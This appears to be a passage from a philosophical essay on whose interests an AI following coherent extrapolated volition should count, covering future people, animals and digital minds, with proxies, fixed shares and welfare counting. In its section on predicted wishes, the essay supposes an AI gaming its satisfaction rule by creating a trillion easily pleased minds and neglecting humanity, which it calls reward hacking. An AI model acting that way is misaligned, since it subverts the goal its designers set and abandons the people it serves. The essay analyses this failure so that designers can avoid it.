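Yudkowsky argues that putting mammals in the base could make a mistake permanent if they do not matter morally, whereas leaving them out does no lasting damage even if they do. If people ought to care about mammals, nearly everyone would conclude this after enough thought, and the AI would act accordingly. If people would not reach that conclusion, he says, then it is not right. By the same reasoning, designers would not have to decide how much the people of 2226 count, because reflection would settle it.

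The claim that concern for future people was not right if it would not survive ideal reflection depends on what "right" means. Yudkowsky identifies what is right with what the speaker would want after ideal reflection. Someone who thinks moral truth is independent of anyone's wishes can agree that reflection is useful but think it might miss something. The claim has a problem even on Yudkowsky's theory, because coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) acts on what most people would agree in wanting. If you would care about future people after ideal reflection and most others would not, their indifference does not show that you were wrong.

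Moret replies that doubt about whether a being matters is a poor reason to leave it out. If an action has a real chance of harming someone, that chance already counts against it. This kind of doubt hardly arises for future humans, since nobody thinks they will be unable to feel pain. But people do disagree about what the living owe them and how to treat someone whose existence depends on the decision. Reflection might help with those disagreements, so this part of Yudkowsky's case is stronger for future humans than Moret's reply suggests.

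Even if values are idealized through reflection, designers must choose whose values to start from. Baum's point that designers cannot leave standing to the AI applies here, because letting living people admit others later is itself a decision about standing. His example is posthumans, people whom technology has changed so much that they are no longer quite human. A poll found that most Americans opposed a range of technologies for enhancing people. If humanity still preferred to remain human after reflection, a superintelligence following CEV might prevent posthumans from ever existing. If posthumans had standing, the AI could balance their wish to exist against that preference. It is debatable whether beings who may never exist can have such a wish, but the designers' choice of whose values to start from could still determine whether posthumans ever exist.

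### Strange wishes

Yudkowsky also worries that if the AI extrapolated the wishes of every mammal, nonhuman mammals might outvote humans and choose a world in which they rule, with godlike power, over other animals that suffer. He suggests that many intelligent aliens might have wishes as foreign to ours as those of an ichneumonid wasp, whose larvae typically eat other insects alive.

The next few generations of humans are unlikely to be this strange. Yudkowsky thinks the wishes of the dead would probably be less alien than those of the other outsiders he considers, and the same is presumably true of people born in the next century. The more distant future is harder to judge. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a future in which some people remain human, some enhance their bodies, and others move their minds onto computers and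 alter themselves in many different ways.

But alien wishes are mainly a reason not to count someone's views. A designer could still count the welfare of later beings.

Moret thinks the danger is small even if the AI does count animals' wishes, because prey have wishes too. Few desires are stronger than the desire to escape unbearable suffering, so in any future with much suffering, the victims' wishes would heavily outweigh the predators'. This argument is plausible for extreme suffering but less reassuring about ordinary conflicts, where strange wishes could win simply because many beings held them.

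### Paying for your own concern

If only a minority of people would care about animals after reflection, Yudkowsky thinks that minority should have to protect animals out of its own share of influence. He imagines the AI settling disagreements through something like a parliament, in which each person's extrapolated self can use its influence on the issues it cares about most. A vegan could devote much of that influence to animals. If the programmers built protection for animals into the AI from the start, the vegan could use that influence on other issues, but people who do not care about animals could ask why the programmers had taken the vegan's side.

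This arrangement protects outsiders well when the majority gains little from harming them. Yudkowsky expects that few people will gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence exists, so a small, determined minority should be able to prevent it. The unborn are often in a worse position, because living people can gain by using up what later people will need. In the mineral case, living people give up 10 units if they leave the deposit in the ground.

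If the unborn receive only what living people choose to give them, the burden falls on the people who care about them. Suppose ten people each hold a tenth of the world's resources. Two of them care about the unborn and give them half of their shares, while the other eight give nothing. The unborn get a tenth of everything, and each carer ends up with half as much as each of the others. If the designers instead set a tenth aside for the unborn and divide the rest equally among the ten, the unborn get the same amount even if the carers stop giving, and nearly twice as much if the carers still give away half of their shares.

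| | Each of the eight others | Each of the two carers | The unborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the carers give | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| A tenth set aside, carers stop giving | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| A tenth set aside, carers still give half | 9% | 4.5% | 19% |

It is fair for only the carers to bear the burden of protecting the unborn if their concern is a private taste, like a love of opera. It is unfair if everyone has a duty to the unborn, because the other eight are then leaving the carers to fulfill a duty that all ten share. Yudkowsky wants programmers to stay out of this dispute, but placing the burden only on the carers takes a side by treating their concern as a private taste. Moret objects for a similar reason to calling the arrangement impartial. It is impartial between living people who care and those who don't, but it leaves out the beings they disagree about.

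The carers may achieve more than their share suggests, because they can trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in the Forethought essay, compare them to a rich collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. The collector can get most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because the coins' owners would rather have the money. Similarly, a minority that cares about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them well, if this is cheap. Suppose the eight are about to bury toxic waste in containers that will leak after 150 years, and better containers would cost 1 percent of all resources. The carers could pay for the better containers and still have most of their gift left.

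But the carers' willingness to pay also exposes them to threats. Someone who had planned to use the better containers anyway could threaten to use the cheap ones unless the carers paid. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone who threatens to mistreat animals to extract resources from an animal lover. They also warn that a majority could ban what the minority values, and that trade helps less if only a few people hold power, because those few may not include anyone with the right values.

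In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's argument that threats rule out one version of the parliament, in which a randomly chosen member gets complete control if negotiations fail. Suppose 1 percent of members would use that control to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the best future would be good. A 1 percent chance of it would cancel out the value of the best future, so the other members might hand over everything to avoid it. Even under a better rule, people who care about future beings would have more to lose from threats than people who care only about themselves, because others could hurt them by hurting those beings.

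### Russell's argument about machines that care too much

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what they are, and it should learn about them ultimately from human behaviour. Under his proposal, the machine would model each living person's preferences separately rather than apply a single code of values to everyone. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes him as saying that nobody he knows in the field believes there is a universal set of human values to put into a machine.

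According to Moret, Russell argues that human preferences already include some concern for animals' well-being, and that people often act against that concern because they are short-sighted. A machine with more foresight would serve that concern better. Russell also thinks it would be hard to justify building a machine that cares about animals directly, because the machine would then care about them more than people do.

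Many people want to leave the world in good condition for future generations but don't plan far enough ahead, and a machine could make up for this. But the machine can only act on concern that people already have. The results of Russell's method also depend on how the machine measures that concern. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would drive fast too, while a car that asked her how people should drive would save fuel, which would be better for future people.

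The claim that people shouldn't build a machine that cares more than they do is less convincing. People often accept rules stricter than their everyday inclinations. A person may donate to charity by automatic payment because they know they would otherwise spend the money. Someone who thinks they care too little about later generations could have the same reason to want a machine that cares more. This argument does not apply to people who are content to care very little. They could fairly complain that the machine was serving somebody else's preferences.

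### The living as a natural coalition

Yudkowsky sees that some of his reasons for leaving out mammals would also justify leaving out most of humanity. The AI's builders could limit the base to themselves on the grounds that they might be wrong to include everyone else, that other people might have horrifying wishes, and that their own extrapolated selves would take care of the rest of humanity if that was right.

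He therefore relies on the need for agreement. Living people can support an AI project, permit it, or fight over it, and he wants to avoid a struggle for control of the world. "Everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out to all of them. People who disagree about almost everything could accept it in advance, much as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree to let an experiment decide. Nonhuman mammals, the dead, and the unborn cannot support a project or object to being left out.

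Some defenders of CEV argue that a place in the base reflects only whose cooperation the builders need, not moral status. They say that people who care about animals or descendants can already protect them through their own extrapolated wishes. They also warn that if designers began adding groups on moral grounds, other people would demand places for their ancestors, forests or gods, and the coalition might break up.

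This is a serious practical argument. Even Moret, who favours a much wider base, concedes that pushing for one against determined opposition could provoke a backlash and leave non-human beings worse off. But as an account of who should count, the argument has the ugly implication that a laboratory able to take control of the world unopposed would have no reason to include anyone else, because it would need nobody's cooperation. Yudkowsky avoids this implication by also appealing to decency, describing CEV as roughly the least "jerky" thing a builder could do.

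Yudkowsky also cites decency as a reason to include young children, uncontacted tribes and people whose frozen bodies doctors may one day revive. None of them can vote for or against anything now. He says that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead ones. He adds that their relatives might take offence, that including them keeps the boundary of who counts simple, and that they will "actually be present in the future".

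Including children but not the dead because children will be present in the future seems to be a reason to include people not yet born as well. A child born a year after the AI starts will probably live under it for much longer than a 90-year-old who is in the base. Living people might also object on behalf of their future relatives, since many hope to have grandchildren.

A defender of CEV can point to two differences between children and future people. Designers know which children exist, whereas the AI's own actions will affect which people are ever born. Including future people would also make the boundary less stable, because a group could increase its share of votes by having more descendants or, in the case of digital minds, by making copies. These are good reasons not to give every possible person a vote, but the coalition could still give future people direct standing. Its members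 could agree to give future people's welfare a fixed weight without giving anyone new a vote.

Moret also doubts that what seems obvious to people now is a good guide. If an earlier society had chosen the base, leaving out many powerless humans might have seemed as natural as leaving out animals does today. He thinks that society would have done much better to consider the moral reasons for including each group.

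### A chief executive's conscience

Moret compares CEV with two imaginary alternatives, in which the AI extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive of the company that builds it, or only the wishes of men. Everyone else would count only to the extent that the executive, or men, would care about them after long reflection. Most people would reject the first plan because reflection might not lead the executive to care about all of humanity equally. Moret thinks they should be uneasy about CEV for the same reason, since extrapolating only living humans' wishes poses a similar risk to all other sentient beings.

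Moret adds that the gamble is probably worse with CEV. People tend to care more about those who are close and similar to them, and animals and digital minds are further from humans than women are from men. Factory farming also gives some evidence of how people treat animals when they gain from it. Moret asks readers to imagine a world in which men kept women in comparable conditions. Anyone there would have much stronger reasons to distrust an AI based only on men's wishes.

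The comparison is less damning for future humans, who belong to our species and include our own descendants. The cases also differ in practice, because women would know about an AI that extrapolated only men's wishes and could fight it, while only living people can start a conflict on behalf of the unborn. Builders therefore face less risk if they leave out the unborn, though this doesn't make the exclusion any fairer.

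Affection protects some interests better than others. Many men who loved their wives and daughters, and may have fed, housed and defended them, once refused women the vote. Baum thinks children need standing less than future generations do because parents invest so much in them, but people living 200 years from now will not have parents in the base. Baum also thinks that without standing from the outset, future generations' interests would very probably get little consideration, and that the number of people affected could be enormous, since the Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years.

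Moret gives several reasons why digital minds could be at greater risk than future humans. Copying a suffering digital mind might take far fewer resources than raising a child. Humans who suffer try to change their situation or stop having children, so it takes effort to keep a large human population in misery, whereas a population of digital minds might go on suffering without any such effort. Their makers might also fail to notice the suffering. An AI might create such minds by accident, for example as components of its own software or as inhabitants of detailed simulations of history. Many people who would be horrified by this might never learn about it. CEV would help with that ignorance, because extrapolated people know what the AI knows, but it would not help if they knew about the suffering and did not mind.

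### Yudkowsky's "selfish bastards"

Yudkowsky himself raises what he calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose that 90 percent of people would, after any reasonable extrapolation, want a world in which they had rights but could create and hurt artificial people. They would enjoy this so much that even a strongly opposed minority could not outweigh their preference. The artificial people do not exist when the AI starts, so the problem directly concerns future beings.

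He accepts that the case undermines his own reasons for giving everyone a share of control. The project's builders could no longer claim to be fair to everyone, because the result would be unfair to the artificial people. Denying the 90 percent a share would not betray the project's supporters, since the 90 percent had never supported it. The builders also could not claim to be deferring to a wiser process, because they would still think its answer was terrible.

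Yudkowsky suggests adding checks. The AI would first extrapolate the wishes of everyone on Earth. It would then extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors, who could approve or reject the result but not edit it. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated will that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. If the contributors rejected the new result too, the AI would shut down safely.

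He thinks those left out would have little reason to complain, since they would have done the same to others. But the procedure protects the artificial people only if the contributors care about them, or if the test for whether someone ignores others covers beings who do not exist yet. A person who is kind to every living human but willing to create digital servants who suffer would pass the test if "others" means only living people.

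With the checks, the artificial people therefore depend on the concern of a smaller group instead of everyone's. That may well be an improvement, because people who build an AI with CEV in mind have probably thought more about digital minds than most people. But the artificial people still have only indirect standing, even though Yudkowsky describes their treatment in this example as a matter of fairness to them.

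### Whether reflection would make people care enough

All this matters less if reflection would reliably make people care about future beings. Reflection would probably help, because idealized people would hear the arguments that future people would make if they could. This partly answers a worry in the Forethought essay, where MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that much past moral progress happened because mistreated groups spoke up for themselves. Chickens and people who do not yet exist cannot do that, and engineers might design digital minds never to complain.

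Reflection does not always lead people to favour creating future people, as Baum's example of David Benatar shows. Benatar opposes having children because he thinks it is bad to harm people by bringing them into existence, but not good to benefit them by doing so. CEV would probably not act on one philosopher's conclusion, because it depends on agreement. If most people came to share his view, giving future people direct standing might not prevent human extinction, since Benatar could argue that he was the one taking their welfare seriously.

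The result also depends on how people reflect. Baum notes that Yudkowsky wants people's extrapolated selves to develop together, hoping this will make them nicer. But groups can suffer from groupthink and favour their own members. If everyone taking part belongs to the present generation, the group may favour that generation over later ones.

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises deeper doubts about letting an imagined, better-informed self decide what you should value. This had been his best guess at the right account of value, but he came to think that it could not provide the authoritative standard people want from it. He groups his worries under circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. The case of future people illustrates the first two. Suppose one method of idealization gives you complete statistics about the next thousand years, and another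 lets you experience, in full detail, a day in the life of each of a thousand future people. You might care much more about future people after the second method, and nothing about you today settles which version is the real you. You could ask which method your idealized self would choose, but answering that already requires a method of idealization.

Designers who pick the second method because it produces more concern for future people have already decided that future people deserve more concern. In effect, they have given future people extra weight through the choice of method, which is harder for others to notice and dispute. The worry about passivity is that people treat their values as something to discover, when at some point they have to decide what to care about. A designer who expects to learn through reflection whether future people count may be avoiding a decision that can't be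 made that way.

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that present agreement is weak evidence that people would agree after reflecting under good conditions. People have done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more. Similarly, two people who start from the same place will still be close together after each walks 10 metres, but they may be far apart after 100 miles. People also agree that things such as health and wealth are valuable partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. This agreement may disappear once everyone has plenty and begins to pursue different ultimate goals.

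The essay also suggests that if there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants, they may be so strange that people are not moved by them. If there are no such truths, nothing obvious draws people with different starting points towards the same conclusion. Two people could both become utilitarians who care only about pleasant experience and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of minds should have them.

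However, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would agree closely enough to produce a future nearly as good as possible, which is a very demanding standard. People who disagree about what the best future would be might still agree that nobody should bury waste that will poison their descendants. This more limited agreement could be enough for CEV to protect future people from the worst harms.

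CEV is supposed to leave things alone where people disagree. That seems harmless when each person can choose for themselves, as with pizza toppings. But if idealized people could not agree on how much to leave for later generations, and the AI therefore did nothing, living people could use up the mineral. Later people would then lose 50 units because of a disagreement they had no part in.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss whether wealth will make people more generous. Once people have satisfied most of their personal wants, an extra dollar does little more for them, but it may still do a lot for somebody else. Someone with even weak altruistic wishes might then give away most of a vast fortune. If this is right, others would soon join the two carers in the example. But so far, the world's billionaires give away only about 6 percent of what their wealth could earn. They have about 16 trillion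 dollars, which would earn about 800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away about 50 billion a year. Some selfish wishes, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival, may also have no natural limit.

People may also refuse to follow their idealized selves. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe someone who is buying their partner a birthday present but suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they would see no special reason to favour their partner over a stranger. Most people would still buy the present. This affects whether people would agree to build an AI that follows their idealized values, but it is not a direct objection to relying on idealized concern, because a working CEV would act on the reflective wish anyway. The more reflection increased people's concern for future people, the more they might see their idealized selves as strangers giving their property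 away.

### Goodwill that someone could withdraw

Even if reflection would make nearly everyone care a great deal about future beings, one could object that those beings would be safe only because living people turned out to be kind. Political philosophers have argued similarly that a slave with a gentle master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel whenever he liked.

The comparison does not fit CEV perfectly, because a master can change his mind from one day to the next, while CEV does not follow people's passing moods. If people's idealized concern for future people is strong, a bad harvest or a selfish politician would not change it. Future people's protection is insecure mainly because designers cannot know the result before they run the extrapolation. It would also become insecure again if the AI repeated the extrapolation later with a different population, or if Yudkowsky's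 contributors could reject a result for being too generous.

The objection still partly holds, because future people's losses would count only if someone alive cared about them. Moret's alternative would add beings to the base as they come into existence, which would end this dependence, but only from then on.

Living people would also have to grant direct standing, as men granted women the vote. Women could then use their votes to defend their position, so they depended less on men's goodwill afterwards, but the unborn would have no such means of defence. If designers gave the unborn direct weight, its survival would depend on how difficult it was for later designers, governments or users to remove it. An AI whose goals nobody can change would make that weight very secure, but it would also make any mistake in it just as hard to correct.

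Supporters of direct standing also face a difficulty if they fear that even fully informed and reflective people would care too little about the future, because they must then rely on designers who are neither fully informed nor fully reflective. Those designers might care more about the future than most people do, but they would be imposing their own values on everyone else, as Yudkowsky feared. They could answer that leaving future people out also imposes something on those people.

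A designer who is unsure how much living people would care about future people might give future people direct weight as a safeguard. This helps most if living people's concern turns out to be low, but it can give future people too much weight if that concern is high. If living people already cared about the people of 2226 as much as about themselves, and the AI gave those people full weight as well, it would count each unit of their welfare twice. The AI would then leave the mineral in the ground even if it were worth 10 units to living people and only 6 to the people of 2226. A designer could avoid this by making the direct weight a minimum that applies only when living people's concern falls below it.

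## Ways to give future beings weight of their own, and how they can fail

Designers who want an AI to give future beings weight of their own must first decide whether it should count what someone says on those beings' behalf, its own predictions of their wishes, or their welfare. They could also reserve a fixed share of influence for future beings, however many there turn out to be, or give each being standing when it comes into existence. The difficulty with most of these designs is that a powerful AI's decisions affect who will exist, so the AI can partly choose whom it has to satisfy.

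### Human proxies

Baum thinks proxies may be the only way to learn the views of beings whom nobody can survey or observe. Proxy voting already works among living people. A voter who cannot attend picks a trusted associate, explains what they want, and can complain if the associate ignores it. The people of 2226 cannot choose or instruct a proxy today, so someone alive now would have to choose one for them, and that proxy would be long dead by the time they could complain.

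Proxies could also hold enormous power. Suppose 100 proxies cast votes for 100 billion people who might be born over the next thousand years. Each proxy would hold a billion votes, and together they would outvote today's eight billion people by more than twelve to one. If the proxies had unusual opinions about religion or economics, those opinions would prevail too.

A proxy doesn't guarantee direct standing either. If the proxies give future people only what they personally feel like giving, future people still depend on the concern of living people, and now of just 100 of them. Written duties might help, such as an instruction to protect clean water regardless of how the proxy feels. Researchers have tested human proxies in the laboratory, and some governments have set up public offices for future generations.

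### Language models that speak for absent people

A language model could take the proxy's place. *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* (Scheuermann and Aristidou, 2024) proposes this for future people and for nature, and separates a right to voice from a right to decide. An AI with neither right might only set aside time on a meeting's agenda for absent groups. An AI with a voice could argue for them, and one with both rights could also vote. If the AI can only speak, living people still decide whether to act on what they hear, so future people have only indirect standing.

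Scheuermann and Aristidou did not test the idea. They want stakeholders and experts to check what the AI says, but future people cannot check it because they do not exist yet.

Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tested a tool of this kind with 19 students at a three-day assembly on making their university carbon-free by 2050. The tool transcribed each group's discussion, and a language model invented three people whom the group's decisions might affect, with jobs, incomes and life stories. The model then described where each one disagreed with the students and what the students had overlooked. The students rated the tool highly for starting discussions about missing perspectives but lower for its suggested questions, which some found too general. Some groups adopted questions about what the policies would cost small businesses.

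The invented people were often local business owners or university maintenance staff. Although the plan ran to 2050, the tool usually invented people living today, so a model asked to find missing perspectives may not include future generations unless prompted. One student also worried that the tool could become a poor substitute for inviting real people. That objection is serious for a local business owner, who could be invited, but much weaker for people not yet born, who can't be.

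A larger experiment used voices from the future, but only to persuade. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, randomly assigned American parents to read a factual climate report, AI-written letters from a stranger in 2050, or similar letters from their own child. Each version described two futures, one with strong climate policies and one without. Among the 1,654 parents who read both descriptions, the letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Letters from the parent's own child worked no better than letters from a stranger.

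The groups may not have been fully comparable, because 659 parents finished both texts in the report group but only 515 and 480 did in the two letter groups. Still, the parents felt more for future people without doing detectably more for them, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that giving future people a voice will be enough. An AI spokesman with a vote would not have to change anyone's mind, but designers would need to know whether it represented future people accurately.

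Researchers usually check how well a model represents people by comparing its answers with theirs. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes a project that used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train models to predict individuals' political preferences. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) calls an AI that matches people's stated preferences a delegate, and one that serves their long-term interests a trustee. Nobody can check a delegate for the people of 2226, because they have not stated any preferences. A model trained on today's writing might misjudge them, much as Yudkowsky's Americans of 1800 would have misjudged the America of 2000. The model could instead act as a trustee, but then somebody has to tell it what counts as those people's interests.

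Designers could also simulate a whole assembly of future people, like the one Rawls rejected, but tests with simulated present-day citizens give reason for caution. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), AI agents debated and often changed their stated positions. But five of the six models ended with nearly the same average mix of positions whether or not the agents could see one another's contributions, so most of the change apparently did not depend on anyone's arguments. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) adds that language models lack the variety of perspectives that makes human deliberation useful, and that assigning them different personas does not provide it. A hundred simulated people from 2226 might therefore all express the opinion of one present-day model.

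Even accurate spokesmen for future beings would leave what *Habermolt* (2026) calls a legitimacy gap, because they make decisions for people instead of letting them decide. *Habermolt* describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for living users, who can object, unlike future beings.

### Predicted wishes and the trillion easily pleased minds

An AI could predict future beings' wishes itself instead of relying on a spokesman. Moret imagines it building a detailed model of each mind and working out that mind's idealized wishes. He believes at least a rough estimate is possible for future digital minds. Baum notes that people might be able to infer an AI's ethical views from its source code, although the code could be large and complex.

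The wants of people born centuries from now are therefore the hardest to predict, and those of a mind that the AI is about to build to its own design are the easiest. This is unfortunate because the AI can also choose what that mind wants. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives the example of a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist.

Moret uses this possibility to reject what looks like the obvious rule for including future beings, which is that the AI should do whatever best satisfies everyone it expects to exist after it acts. Suppose there are eight billion people, and the AI can create a trillion minds that want only fourteen stars. Afterwards there are 1,008 billion beings, and the new minds hold 1,000/1,008 of the weight, or about 99 percent. If the AI scores each outcome by how fully it satisfies the average being, on a scale from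 0 to 100, the results might look like this:

| | People | New minds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve people, create no minds | 90 | none | 90.0 |
| Create the minds, ignore people | 0 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Create the minds, serve people | 90 | 100 | 99.9 |

The AI scores higher by creating the minds and ignoring humanity than by serving humanity alone. It scores best by doing both, but satisfying people then adds only 0.7 points, so it would neglect them if it could gain slightly more than that elsewhere. An AI that added up satisfaction instead of averaging it would be more dangerous, because it would abandon all eight billion people as soon as it could use their resources to support a little over 7.2 billion extra minds.

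Moret calls this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The rule fails because it lets the AI choose whose wishes it will have to satisfy, even though the AI judges correctly what everyone wants. An AI could also exploit the rule without digital minds, for instance by using up the mineral deposit and then raising children who did not want anything made from it.

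### Admitting newcomers as they arrive

Under the rule Moret prefers, the AI serves the idealized wishes of all sentient beings who exist at a given moment. If its action creates new beings, it adds their wishes before deciding what to do next. The idealized wishes of existing beings therefore determine whether others are created. Existing beings know that the newcomers will have standing, so they would have good reason not to let a trillion fans of fourteen stars take over.

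Once future beings exist, they no longer depend on anyone's kindness, which is an improvement on CEV. But until then they have only indirect standing. If living people care too little about them, the AI uses up the mineral before the people of 2226 receive full weight two hundred years later.

The rule works better for harms that someone can still stop. If people bury waste in cheap containers that will leak after 150 years, the AI will start counting the people at risk as they are born and can dig the containers up in time. Moret concedes that idealized humans might still want to spread wild animals to other planets or run simulations full of suffering minds, but he expects the AI to step in almost as soon as the victims exist, because their wish not to suffer would be so strong.

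That is plausible for a simulation on a computer that the AI controls. It is less plausible for a planet 100 light years away, where victims might wait more than a century for help unless the AI had sent a copy of itself there. Delays matter in simulations too. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans. If the AI updated its list of beings once a day, a mind running 1,000 times faster could suffer for nearly three years of its own time before the AI counted it.

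The rule could also give selfish people who expect newcomers to share control soon a reason to use up the mineral now. They could also create only newcomers who agree with them. Moret's safeguard works well against a takeover that everyone alive would hate, but does little to prevent one that most of them would welcome. Designers could reduce these risks by giving the welfare of future beings a minimum weight from the start, while also applying Moret's rule to newcomers once they exist.

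Baum's example of posthumans shows another limit of waiting until beings exist to give them standing. If the AI never allowed posthumans to exist, they would never gain standing. Baum finds it ironic that some supporters of CEV want to give standing only to humanity but also favour a transition to posthumanity.

Designers could give possible posthumans a say, as Baum suggests. But then it is hard to see why possible minds that want only fourteen stars should not get a say too. Unlimited kinds of mind might exist, and the AI could satisfy some of them with very few resources. It seems safer to leave out beings who may never exist, since they will not suffer from never existing. But leaving them out may lead the AI not to create extraordinarily happy minds, which Shulman and Bostrom point out would be a catastrophe on views that value creating good new lives.

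### Speaking for particular future people

Proxies often sound more convincing when they speak for a particular person. Suppose the AI uses up the mineral, and a woman named Ana grows up without it in 2226. Her life is hard but worth living. A proxy might say that the AI harmed her, but the AI's choice did not make her worse off, because she would almost certainly never have existed if the AI had left the mineral in the ground. Like a different savings rate, leaving it there would have changed who was born over the next 200 years.

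Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It undermines complaints made on behalf of particular distant people, even when everyone in 2226 is worse off than the different people who would have lived if the AI had saved the mineral. The letters that Powdthavee and colleagues used avoid the problem because the parents' children had already been born, so the same child could write from both futures, which nobody living in 2226 could honestly do.

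Some people believe that morality concerns only how we treat people who exist anyway. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of this view would give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and that most people would reject it for that reason. They find milder versions more attractive, such as giving existing people some extra weight or holding that we have strong reasons not to create miserable lives.

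A proxy can avoid the problem by speaking for whoever lives in 2226. It then compares how well people would live with and without the mineral, even though they would be different people. The 50 units in the mineral case already work this way. But if the two populations also differ in size, the proxy needs a view on whether it is better to have more people, and future people's preferences cannot settle that.

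### Counting welfare instead of views

Designers could count future beings' welfare and ignore their opinions. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) points out that nobody could then bias the AI by changing people's values. Someone might still bias it by changing how much the beings can feel.

Digital minds might also gain far more welfare from the same resources than humans do. Suppose, as Shulman and Bostrom do, that the energy one human needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which gives 120 months of life instead of one. Each mind might enjoy life more than a human can, too. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers could build minds whose pleasures were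 as strong as the worst human agonies.

Shulman and Bostrom call beings that turn resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency "super-beneficiaries". Once such beings exist, simple utilitarianism implies that humans should give them everything and, if humans are no longer useful, die out. Most moral theories do not demand this, but ordinary institutions could still run into problems. Digital minds could multiply so quickly that a government paying everyone an equal basic income might have to lower it below what a human needs to survive. If the government paid according to benefit instead, it would fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day of life for a human.

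*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom mix up two possibilities. One is that a single digital mind might benefit more from resources than a human does, and the other is that a huge number of ordinary digital minds might together outweigh humanity. The distinction is useful for designers because a cap on how much any individual can count would limit the weight of a single ecstatic mind but not the combined weight of a trillion ordinary ones.

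Baum's 2024 paper suggests a hybrid, in which an AI mainly maximizes total welfare and follows people's values wherever this would not reduce the total much. That might work in a world of humans, but if super-beneficiaries were possible, almost anything humans kept for themselves would reduce total welfare substantially, so people's values would decide very little.

### Fixed shares and copied voters

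An AI could give all future beings together a fixed share of the total weight and leave the rest to the living, so that influence would not depend entirely on how many beings are in each group. Baum's example of a fixed share is the United States Senate, where each state has two senators whatever its population, under a 1787 compromise that protected the small states.

In the mineral case, suppose living people do not care about later people at all. If later people's share is *s*, the AI saves the mineral when

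*s* × 50 > (1 − *s*) × 10,

which means when *s* is more than one sixth. A share of a quarter would be plenty, and creating a trillion new minds would not increase it.

Within that quarter, however, the size of each group still matters. If a trillion digital minds and ten billion future humans each had equal weight, the humans would hold about 1 percent of the quarter, or 0.25 percent of the total. Designers could give each group its own share, but then they would have to decide which group included a person who had moved onto a computer. They would also have to divide the share over time. If they split the quarter equally among 100 generations, and only one of these could use the mineral, that generation's 50 units would count for too little to save the mineral. Whoever sets these divisions can favour one side, as politicians do when they draw electoral districts.

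A fixed share may also be unfair to the larger group. Baum compares apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority denied black people the vote, with excluding AIs merely because they would outvote humans. But if AIs can copy themselves, counting every copy equally could let them control the whole decision.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person who makes copies of themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. Someone who made 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy, so nobody could win an election by paying for more copies. This seems reasonable while the copies still think alike, but it is harder to defend once they have lived separate lives and come to disagree, because each would still have almost no say. Shulman and Bostrom recommend asking whether we would accept such rules for humans. They think societies would probably limit how many babies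 each person could make if people could make one every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

Resources are easier to divide than votes. Shulman and Bostrom imagine giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent of all resources and humans 0.01 percent. Someone who wanted only to maximize total welfare would get about 99.99 percent of what they wanted. Ordinary humans might get more than 90 percent of what they wanted, because digital minds could make the world so rich that even 0.01 percent of it would be a fortune. But dividing resources cannot settle a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to create a new kind of mind at all.

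Humans would also need a way to keep their 0.01 percent once digital minds vastly outnumbered them. One approach Shulman and Bostrom consider is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They admit that building minds to consent may be objectionable, just as it might be objectionable to engineer children's genes to make the children support their parents' institutions. The approach also resembles the trick that defeated Moret's obvious rule, because the creators would be choosing voters they already knew how to please.

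### Manipulation and mistakes

People might also try to change whom the AI counts. In a 2024 paper, Baum imagines two countries, one that invests in AI and one that invests in weapons. The first builds a powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the AI follows the values of the survivors. This is consistent with the AI's rule about who has standing, because the rule counts only living people. Baum concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard for judging manipulation, and that they cannot get it from society's combined values, because the manipulation changes those values.

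Past violence has changed the result an AI would get from aggregating living people's values. Baum notes that Indigenous peoples tend to value future generations and nonhumans more than other populations do. If colonizers had not killed so many Indigenous people, more people alive today might hold those values. This matters most under indirect standing, where later generations depend entirely on how much living people care about them.

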